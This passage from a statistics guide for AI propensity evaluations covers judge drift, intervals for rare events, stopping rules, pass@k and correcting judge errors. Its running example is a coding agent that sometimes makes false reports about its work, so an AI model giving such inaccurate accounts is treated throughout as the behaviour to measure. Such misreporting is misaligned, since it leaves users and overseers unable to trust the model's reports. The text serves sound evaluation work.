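Saha and Ramdas prove that their test eventually detects any process in which each outcome depends on the one before, apart from some extreme cases. But it is poor at detecting slow drift, because two neighbouring runs have almost the same rate and their order reveals very little. It would miss the service that gives 500 honest replies and then 500 false ones, since the two outcomes in every pair are the same and the gambler never places a bet. Vovk's *Testing randomness* (2019) reviews methods that are better suited to that case. They rank each new observation among the earlier ones, and the gambler bets against the ranks being evenly spread,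 so he would quickly make money once the false replies began. Some versions are designed for indefinite monitoring and limit how often false alarms occur.

### Did the model change, or the judge?

If a language model judges the samples, a change in the measured rate could come from the judge rather than the model being sampled. An evaluator can't tell which from new samples alone, because more false reports and a stricter judge can produce the same verdicts.

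Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a fixed set of "anchors", old items that people have already scored. The current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor after every few new items. Since the anchors never change, a change in the system under test cannot affect their scores, but a change in the judge can. For each anchor, Li takes the judge's score minus the human score, rescales this gap to a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and compares it with the original judge's average gap $q_0$ by means of a bet:

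$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier gaps. If the judge hasn't changed, $e_i$ averages 1, and the product of all the $e_i$ so far is the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. This gambler profits if the judge becomes harsher, and a second one with the opposite sign profits if it becomes more lenient. A data set with five scoring criteria has ten gamblers, and the test raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 times their starting wealth, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 10%.

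A separate set of bets is used to test for falling scores on new items. If only this test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the test on the anchors also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of items afterwards (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge has changed.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one after every five items. When a newer version of the judge replaced the old one without notice, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on a set of rated assistant replies. On a set of summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 runs and missed the change in the other ten. Li notes that this was partly an easy case. The newer judge was more lenient and the main monitor detects only falling scores, so the switch gave the method no grounds for attributing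 the change to the system.

A stricter scoring prompt was a better test because it also lowered the scores on new items. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant replies and in every run on the summaries. With a window of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 runs on the assistant replies. The number of anchors mattered even more. In 60 runs that simulated a change in the judge alone, with 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 items, the method attributed the change to the system 48 times.

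For comparison, Li ran an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new score arrived, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant replies in which nothing had changed.

For a propensity evaluation, the anchors would be old transcripts, some with the behaviour and some without. An evaluator can detect a change in the judge without human labels, by comparing its new verdicts on the anchors with its old ones. A shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and human labels would also reveal the change, because the labels are fixed. With the labels, the evaluator can also tell whether the new judge is closer to human opinion than the old one, which matters when correcting for the judge's errors.

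The method has some limitations. If the judge changes only on one topic, anchors on other topics make the change harder to detect. If the judge and the system both change, the method returns "judge" by design, and the evaluator has to investigate the system separately. If people's standards shift, someone has to label the anchors again.

### What a passed test leaves open

A high p-value means that one statistic showed no clear pattern in one set of outcomes. The order may still contain a pattern that another statistic, or the same statistic with more data, would detect. With 8 events in 200 runs, a test would usually miss a threefold fall in the rate, so an evaluator who reports a passed test should also report how large a change it could have detected.

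Tests of order also cannot detect a fault that affects all the samples equally. If a temperature setting never reached the provider, the replies may still be exchangeable, but they come from the wrong configuration. Only a comparison with something outside the set, such as replies from a trusted copy of the model, can detect this.

The way evaluators collect samples can protect them from wrong conclusions better than any later test. Suppose a service makes false reports at a rate of 2% from Monday to Thursday and 10% on Friday, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tests one prompt on Monday and another on Friday, the second will seem to produce false reports five times as often. Each day's samples are exchangeable, so tests of order within each prompt would not reveal the problem. If the evaluator instead sends the two prompts in random order, with equal numbers of requests on each of the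 five days, both have an expected rate of 3.6%. Chance decides which prompt gets the Friday slots, so a permutation test of the difference between the prompts is valid even though the service's rate changes on Friday.

When all the requests use the same prompt, shuffling their order changes nothing, but the evaluator can still send them at random times. If they pick each time independently from the whole working week and use a new session for every request, the samples, listed in the order the times were picked, are i.i.d. at the week's average rate of 3.6%. If the evaluator has kept the timestamps, sorting the samples by time may still reveal the bad Friday.

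## Estimating the rate for a single prompt

Suppose a coding agent makes 3 false reports in 200 i.i.d. runs on one prompt, a frequency of 1.5%. Any particular series with 3 false reports and 197 other replies has probability $p^3(1-p)^{197}$, where $p$ is the propensity, and there are about 1.3 million such series. In general, the number of events $x$ in $n$ samples follows the binomial distribution:

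$$P(x \mid p) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

With the data fixed and $p$ allowed to vary, the same expression is the likelihood of $p$. A count of 3 in 200 has a probability of 22.6% if $p$ is 1.5%, 6.1% if $p$ is 0.5% and 2.7% if $p$ is 4%. The likelihood is highest at the observed frequency $x/n$, but it falls slowly on both sides, so the evaluator should report a range. (All of this concerns one prompt, and $p$ can be very different for the next one.)

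### Four intervals for 3 events in 200

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. With $\hat p = x/n$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 3 in 200 this gives -0.2% to 3.2%. The negative lower end is obviously wrong, but the upper end is a more serious problem because it can be too low. The formula calculates the standard error from $\hat p$, so when $\hat p$ is too low by chance, the standard error is too small as well.

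The Wilson interval avoids this by giving each candidate value of $p$ its own standard error. It contains every $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 4\%$, for example, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the observed rate of 1.5% is 1.8 standard errors away and 4% is in the interval. Solving the inequality, which is quadratic in $p$, gives an interval from 0.5% to 4.3%.

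The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer events would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more events would have that probability.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution for $p$. A Beta$(a, b)$ prior, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, is convenient because multiplying it by the likelihood of $x$ events in $n$ samples gives another Beta distribution, Beta$(a + x, b + n - x)$. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), 3 events in 200 samples give a posterior of Beta(4, 198), and the middle 95% of this posterior is the 95% credible interval for $p$.

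The last column of the table shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 1.5% and the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times.

| Method | Interval for 3 in 200 | Coverage at a true rate of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | -0.2% to 3.2% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.5% to 4.3% | 97% |
| Exact | 0.3% to 4.3% | 99% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.5% to 4.3% | 97% |

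The normal approximation does badly because, at a true rate of 1.5%, about a fifth of all sets of 200 samples contain at most one event, and its interval then lies entirely below 1.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage in simulations with 3 to 100 samples, drawing the true rates evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 samples, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95%, while the exact ones were wider than necessary. The normal approximation's 2.5-point shortfall understates the problem for low rates, because few rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1 are close to 0. The table shows how much worse the problem is at 1.5%. The simulation also favoured the Beta intervals, because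 it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that those intervals assume. In further simulations with other distributions, their coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The exact interval is still reasonable when overconfidence would be harmful, because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) presents a Python library that calculates Wilson and exact intervals from tabulated results, but warns that both assume independent outcomes. If all 200 samples came from one sticky session, every interval in the table would be too narrow.

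The uniform prior assigns the same probability to a rate between 90% and 91% as to one between 1% and 2%, which few people would believe about false reports. An evaluator who expects a rate near 1% might choose Beta(1, 99) instead. This has the same effect as adding 98 samples without a false report to the uniform prior, and it lowers the posterior mean from 2.0% to 1.3%. If the evaluator states the prior, readers who disagree with it can redo the calculation.

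### When no event occurs

With no events in $n$ samples, the normal approximation gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the evaluator were certain. A better approach starts from the probability of a clean result, which is $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5% for some value of $p$, a clean result counts against that value. The upper bound is therefore the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

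The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. For 0 events in 300 samples, it gives a bound of 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

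The rule is less accurate for small samples. For 0 in 20, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the exact bound for an evaluation method that raised no false alarms on 20 components, but claims only that the false-alarm rate is below 20%, a tolerance fixed in advance.

The bound also depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a collection match a description, sets its bound at the rate where a sample with no matches has a 10% chance instead of 5%, which gives about $2.3/n$. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for the upper tail, which gives about $3.7/n$, or 1.2% for 0 occurrences in 300 samples.

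Safety benchmarks often sample each prompt only a few times. If three samples show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples per configuration and describes failure estimates that start near zero and rise as samples accumulate. For i.i.d. samples, the average of $\hat p$ over many evaluations is $p$ at any sample size, so more samples do not raise it. The typical result for one prompt does change with sample size. At a failure rate of 5%, three samples show no failure 86% of the time, so most evaluators would start with an estimate of zero.

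To claim with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 samples without an event. A model whose rate is below 1% can easily fail this test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A process would need a rate of about 0.017% to pass 95% of the time.

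*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that when the number of trials is limited, some rates are too low for a clean result to be informative. For example, 300 trials will be clean 74% of the time at a rate of 0.1% and 97% at 0.01%, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. Estimating probabilities this small requires methods other than simple counting. The same paper points out that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline replies, could raise a rate enough to measure it.

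### Stopping at the first event

An evaluator who is looking for a rare behaviour may be tempted to sample until it appears and then stop. If the first event comes at sample $N$, the observed frequency is $1/N$. Its average over many such searches is

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,p(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

When the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, nearly five times as high. Searches that end early cause most of this bias. One search in a hundred ends at the first sample with an estimate of 100%, and these searches alone add one percentage point to the average.

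The simplest remedy is to fix $n$ in advance. An evaluator who has already stopped at the first event can set those samples aside and draw a new batch of fixed size. It is also possible to continue until the $r$-th event, for some $r$ of at least 2 chosen in advance, and to report

$$\hat p = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

The estimate $(r-1)/(N-1)$ leaves out the last sample, which is always an event under the stopping rule. The $r$-th event comes at sample $N$ with probability $\binom{N-1}{r-1}p^r(1-p)^{N-r}$. Multiplying this by $(r-1)/(N-1)$ gives $p$ times the probability that event $r-1$ comes at sample $N-1$. Those probabilities add up to one over all $N$, so the estimate averages $p$ and is unbiased. If the evaluator had decided to stop at the third false report, and it came on the agent's 200th run, the unbiased estimate is $2/199$, or 1.0%, rather than $3/200$, or 1.5%.

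The Beta posterior is the same whether the evaluator fixed the number of runs or the number of events. The likelihood is proportional to $p^3(1-p)^{197}$ in both cases, so a uniform prior gives Beta(4, 198). The stopping rule affects how an estimate behaves over many repeated evaluations, including its bias, but not what someone with a given prior should conclude from one set of results.

Stopping when the estimate settles down is risky if the behaviour is rare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure estimates stabilised after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping at that point to save money. But at a rate of 1%, 50 samples contain no event 61% of the time, and the estimate looks stable because it has stayed at zero. It is better to stop when an interval is narrow enough, as Hariri, Samandar and colleagues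 (2025) propose in *Don't Pass@k*. After 50 samples without an event, the Beta interval with a uniform prior still reaches 7%, so an evaluator who wants a width of two percentage points would keep sampling.

### The chance of at least one event in many uses

A user who runs the agent repeatedly may care less about the rate per run than about whether a false report will ever occur. If $p$ stays the same and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event in $k$ runs is

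$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At a rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one false report in 100 runs is 78%. This chance rises with $p$, so the evaluator can convert an interval for $p$ by converting its endpoints. The Wilson interval for 3 false reports in 200 runs becomes 40% to 99%. Even after 0 false reports in 300 runs, the upper bound on $p$ is 1%, and at that rate at least one false report in 1,000 runs is almost certain.

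Putting $\hat p$ into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With a true rate of 1.5% and 200 samples, the estimate for 100 runs averages 70%, while the correct value is 78%.

Researchers who test code generation met the same problem with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. They solved it by averaging over subsets of the samples. In any $k$ of the $n$ samples, the chance of at least one event is exactly $1-(1-p)^k$. The average over all $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets therefore has the right expected value. Of those subsets, $\binom{n-x}{k}$ contain no event, so the unbiased estimate is

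$$1-\frac{\binom{n-x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For 4 events in 10 samples and $k = 3$, this is $1 - 20/120 = 0.83$, compared with $1-0.6^3 = 0.78$ from the simple formula. For 3 events in 200 samples and $k = 100$, it is 88%, compared with 78% from the simple formula. A third option is to average $1-(1-p)^{100}$ over the posterior Beta(4, 198), which gives 80%. Bowyer and colleagues note that such a posterior also provides error bars for the chance of at least one event on a single question. These last three estimates differ far less than the ends of the interval do, so the choice between them matters less than the number of samples.

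When $k$ equals $n$, the unbiased estimator can only be 0 or 1, so it varies greatly from one evaluation to the next. When $k$ exceeds $n$, no unbiased estimator exists, because the expected value of any function of the count is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, while $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$. To predict the chance of at least one occurrence in 10,000 uses from 200 samples, an evaluator has to estimate $p$ and rely on the formula $1-(1-p)^k$.

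### A Bayesian replacement for pass@k

Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should rank models by their estimated success probabilities rather than by pass@k, which is unstable with few samples. Their method, Bayes@N, also handles results with more than two categories, such as correct, partly correct and refused. It starts from a uniform prior over the category probabilities for each question, updates it with the $N$ results, and reports the posterior mean and standard deviation of the average score. With one prompt and yes-or-no outcomes, the method reduces to the Beta posterior, so 3 events in 200 samples give a mean of $4/202$, or 2.0%.

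They ran 11 models 80 times on each question in four sets of competition mathematics problems, and counted the trials needed for the ranking of the models to match the final ranking and stay there. On HMMT'25, Bayes@N needed 44.2 trials on average and the best version of pass@k needed 69.5. On BrUMO'25, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME'25, the Bayes@N ranking did not reliably settle within 80 trials.

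This is good evidence against ranking models by pass@k with few samples, but weaker evidence for Bayesian methods. Hariri and colleagues prove that Bayes@N with a uniform prior ranks models exactly as their average scores do, so simple averaging would have reached a stable ranking just as quickly. The target ranking was also Bayes@N's own ranking after 80 trials, which favours Bayes@N. A separate simulation avoids this bias by replacing the models with biased coins whose success rates are known, and Bayes@N again reached the true ranking faster. Someone who needs the chance of at least one failure in $k$ uses still has to estimate it, whichever method gives the steadier ranking.

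The Bayesian version's advantages are that it gives error bars and can use earlier results as a prior. In the simulation, results from an older version of each "model" helped to rank the new versions when there were few new trials. When too many old results were included, they outweighed the new ones and made the ranking less accurate than it was with no prior information.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

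So far, $x$ has been the number of samples that show the behaviour, but an evaluator usually knows only how many samples the judge flagged. A judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that it flags a sample with the behaviour, and its specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it passes a sample without it. The flagged rate $f$ then combines correct flags with false alarms:

$$f = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0)$$

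Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. For a flagged rate of 3%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is $0.01/0.88$, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 samples, about 114 show the behaviour, and the judge flags 102 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,886, so two thirds of its flags are wrong.

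If this judge had produced the earlier count of 3 in 200, the result would be compatible with no false reports, because the judge would mistakenly flag about 4 of 200 honest replies. The corrected estimate is -0.6%, which evaluators would round up to zero. An interval calculated from the raw flags doesn't account for the judge's errors, whichever formula the evaluator chooses.

Errors in the specificity have a large effect when the behaviour is rare. With the same 3% flagged rate, a specificity of 0.97 would imply a true rate of zero, and 0.99 would imply 2.2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore include this uncertainty in the interval. They estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set that people have also labelled, with $m_0$ samples that lack the behaviour and $m_1$ that show it. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

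$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+p^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 10,000 samples and 100 calibration labels each for samples with and without the behaviour, an estimate of 1.1% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so it is almost useless. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so collecting more samples from the model would hardly reduce it. Raising the number of labelled samples without the behaviour to 2,000 reduces the standard error to 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between the two kinds of sample. In this example, their formula gives about 40 labelled samples without the behaviour for every one with it.

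For rare behaviour, people could instead check every flagged sample. In the example, they would read 300 transcripts and confirm about 102. Dividing by the number of samples and the sensitivity gives $102/(10{,}000 \times 0.90)$, or 1.1% again. Checking removes the false alarms, so the specificity no longer matters, but they still need a good estimate of the sensitivity.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the standard correction. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point, and checked its judgments against 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity). The study then redrew the sensitivity, the specificity and the papers at random 10,000 times to get an interval for the corrected rate. The specificity is based on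 only 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the exact interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, which would be far too wide for estimating the rate of a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the new samples. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of samples changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption can fail badly when an evaluator reuses one calibration for several models. Youden's $J$, defined as $q_0+q_1-1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

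The correction divides by $J$, so it magnifies any mismatch more when the judge is poor. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a shared calibration led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. Evaluators should therefore check the judge on each model they test, and again if the judge changes.

### Asking the same judge several times

A judge's errors don't average out when it gives ten verdicts on each transcript, because some transcripts are harder to judge than others. If a summary is worded so that a false report looks honest, the same judge will probably miss it every time. The verdicts on one transcript share that transcript's probability of a flag, so they are correlated, like samples from one sticky session.

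Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation. They had seven open-weights models judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three versions of the prompt, for 52,500 verdicts. They compared only answers with the same true label, so the difference between right and wrong answers could not inflate the correlation. On the easier set of 150 answers, half of which were correct, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

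A latent class model can estimate a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts without human labels. It treats each item's true label as unknown and finds the two error rates and the overall rate of the behaviour that best fit the number of flags on each item. In the standard version, this number follows one of two binomial distributions, depending on the true label. Correlated verdicts tend to be unanimous, which leads the model to overestimate the judge's accuracy. Zhang and Martinez tested 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, and the model underestimated the judge's total error in all of them. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

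Their alternative gives each item its own probability of a flag, drawn from a Beta distribution. With $\rho$ for the intraclass correlation and $s = (1-\rho)/\rho$, the number of flags $k$ in $N$ verdicts follows

$$k \sim (1-p)\,\text{BetaBin}\big(N,\,(1-q_0)s,\,q_0 s\big) + p\,\text{BetaBin}\big(N,\,q_1 s,\,(1-q_1)s\big)$$

BetaBin is the beta-binomial distribution, which describes a count whose underlying rate comes from a Beta distribution. A large $\rho$ spreads the items' probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the model can fit unanimous verdicts without requiring them to be right. On the easier set, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals contained the true rate of correct answers in 90% of cases, compared with 62% for the binomial version.

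The model needs at least five verdicts per item, and the judge has to flag items with the behaviour more often than items without it. The model can also underestimate the judge's error when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, it estimated the judge's total error at about 0.15 when the true value was 0.25, even with ten verdicts per item. Zhang and Martinez tested the model on data in which 24% or more of the items were positive, so its accuracy for a behaviour with a rate of 1% is unknown.

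Human labels helped much more than extra verdicts. When Zhang and Martinez gave the model the true labels for 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where the judge was better than chance. This probably overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items to match the overall proportion of correct answers. For the judge whose verdicts were least correlated, doubling the number of verdicts from ten to twenty would have raised the effective number of independent verdicts on that set only from 1.81 to 1.89.

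## Estimating rates that differ between prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 1,000 prompts. The first model makes a false report 1% of the time on every prompt. The second always makes a false report on ten of the prompts and never does on the other 990. Both average 1%, so both will produce about ten false reports if the evaluator sends each prompt once. But if the evaluator sends each prompt 100 times, the first model will make at least one false report on about 63% of the prompts (because $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$), and the second on only 1%. A developer could try to repair the second model by finding out what the ten prompts have in common, but this wouldn't help with the first model because its rate is the same on every prompt.

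Replies to the same prompt are exchangeable if the serving system works properly, but replies to different prompts usually aren't. The combined results are partially exchangeable, and each prompt $i$ has its own rate $p_i$. If the evaluator drew the prompts at random from a larger population, these rates are independent draws from one distribution. A general claim about a model is therefore a claim about this distribution, which the average describes only in part.

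### These prompts, or others like them?

The average rate can mean either the average of the $p_i$ over the prompts in the test or the average $\mu$ over the population those prompts came from. A developer who checks every new version against the same 200 prompts probably wants the average for those prompts. Someone who writes that a model "makes false reports 5% of the time" is making a claim about the population, including prompts that nobody has tested.

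Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the second view and treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This assumption is often false, because evaluators tend to write prompts by hand or collect whatever is available. But without some such assumption, the results apply only to the prompts tested.

The margin of error depends on whether the estimate is for a fixed set of prompts or for the population they were drawn from. For a fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from sampling the replies, and it shrinks towards zero as the evaluator collects more of them. An estimate for the population is also uncertain because it depends on which prompts were sampled, and more replies to the same prompts can't reduce that uncertainty.

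An evaluator can also save money by estimating the score on a large benchmark from a random subset of its questions. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, prove that uncertainty about the underlying distribution of rates cancels exactly in this case, because the subset and the full set share that distribution. The resulting bound on the estimate's error does not require a model of how questions differ, but it applies only to the score on that benchmark.

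### Two sources of variance

Suppose the evaluator draws $N$ prompts and takes $R$ samples of each. Across the population, the rates $p_i$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$ (the $b$ is for "between prompts"). For a prompt with rate $p_i$, the observed frequency has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$. Write $\mu_w$ for the population average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance within prompts. The variance of one prompt's frequency is then $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R$, and averaging over $N$ independent prompts divides this by $N$:

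$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

More samples per prompt reduce only the second term. If the evaluator cares only about these $N$ prompts, the first term disappears and the variance is $\mu_w/(NR)$.

The intraclass correlation is $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w)$. Since $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w$ equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of a single outcome, the formula becomes

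$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{NR}\,\big[1 + (R-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction is the variance for $NR$ independent samples, and the bracket is the design effect. The formula is the same as for sticky sessions, with prompts in place of sessions.

Suppose a coding agent makes false reports 1% of the time on nine tenths of prompts and 40% of the time on the rest. The average rate is 4.9%, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.0137, $\mu_w$ is 0.0329 and $\rho$ is 0.29. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for four designs, assuming the test prompts have the same mix as the population.

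| Design | These prompts only | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 sample each | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| 100 prompts, 10 samples each | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 100 prompts, unlimited samples | 0 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.57 | 0.68 |

An evaluator who draws 10 samples for each of 100 prompts and treats them as 1,000 independent samples will calculate a standard error of 0.68 points. That is too large for estimating the average rate on those 100 prompts, and about half the correct value for estimating the average rate in the population the prompts came from. Drawing one sample for each of 1,000 different prompts would make 0.68 correct for the population.

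Zhou and colleagues estimate the two components from $x_i$, the number of events among the $R$ samples of prompt $i$:

$$\hat\mu_w = \frac{1}{NR(R-1)}\sum_i x_i(R-x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2 - \frac{\hat\mu_w}{R}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the frequencies $x_i/R$ across prompts. It overstates the spread of the true rates, because chance alone would make the frequencies differ, so the second formula subtracts the variance due to chance. If the prompts hardly differ, the result can be negative, and it is usually set to zero. With one sample per prompt, neither component can be estimated.

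### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who only wants a correct standard error for the population doesn't need to estimate the components. They can calculate each prompt's frequency and treat the $N$ frequencies as $N$ observations, as Miller recommends. This accounts for repeated samples, but not for families of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage or one scenario with different kinds of pressure.

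For related prompts, Miller uses clustered standard errors. For each family $c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from every prompt's score and adds up the differences to get a total $D_c$. If there are $n$ prompts in all and $n$ is large, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If prompts in a family tend to score above or below average together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If the prompts in each family always score the same, each family counts as one observation.

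On results from Anthropic's models, the correction roughly tripled the standard error for the reading test DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It barely changed for RACE-H, another reading test. PropensityBench's 5,874 tasks come from only 979 scenarios, so for a claim about new scenarios they form at most 979 independent groups. Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of groups to be reliable. With only ten, relying on the central limit theorem is as doubtful as it is with a small number of samples from a single prompt.

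Lowering the temperature to remove the variation within prompts can increase the variation between them, as a simple example from Miller shows. If the chances of a correct answer to yes-or-no questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1, their variance is $1/12$. At temperature zero every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples to $1/4$. If the chances run from $1/3$ to 1 instead, the average also moves, from $2/3$ to $3/4$. This shift is the bigger problem for someone measuring a propensity, because changing the temperature changes the configuration being measured.

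### How much repetition helped on a coding benchmark

Zhou and colleagues estimated these quantities from the coding results they had checked for run-label effects, which included five runs of each problem. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so most repeats added no new information.

With $\rho = 0.744$ and five runs per problem, the design effect is about 4, so a pooled interval, which treats all runs as independent, should be about half as wide as a claim about new problems requires. A bootstrap that resampled the problems, and then the runs within each problem, gave intervals 2.05 times as wide as the pooled ones. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the pooled interval was instead 1.96 times as wide as it should have been, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty as noise between runs.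 With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard could not be told apart.

Going from one run per problem to an unlimited number can divide the variance by at most

$$1 + \frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}$$

This ceiling had a median of 1.34 across models and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

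These figures may not apply to propensities. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.3, and they note that a higher temperature could make runs differ more. They tested only code generation, and most of their problems were either easy or very hard for a given model. The problems were the newest on one website rather than a random sample from a population. In the false-report example above, the ceiling is 3.4, so repetition helps a good deal more.

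The best number of repeats also depends on what a new prompt costs. If each new prompt costs $c_p$ and each sample costs $c_g$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

samples per prompt. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as 100 samples, this gives about 6 for the median coding model and 16 for the false-report example. If prompts are free, one sample of each is best for the average. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, since without repeats nobody can learn how the variance divides.

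### Fitting a distribution of rates

To estimate individual prompts' rates, an evaluator can fit a model to the whole set of results. The simplest is the beta-binomial, which Zhang and Martinez used for a judge's repeated verdicts. It assumes that the $p_i$ come from a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution, with

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

For a prompt with $x_i$ events in $R$ samples, the estimated rate is

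$$\frac{\alpha + x_i}{\alpha + \beta + R}$$

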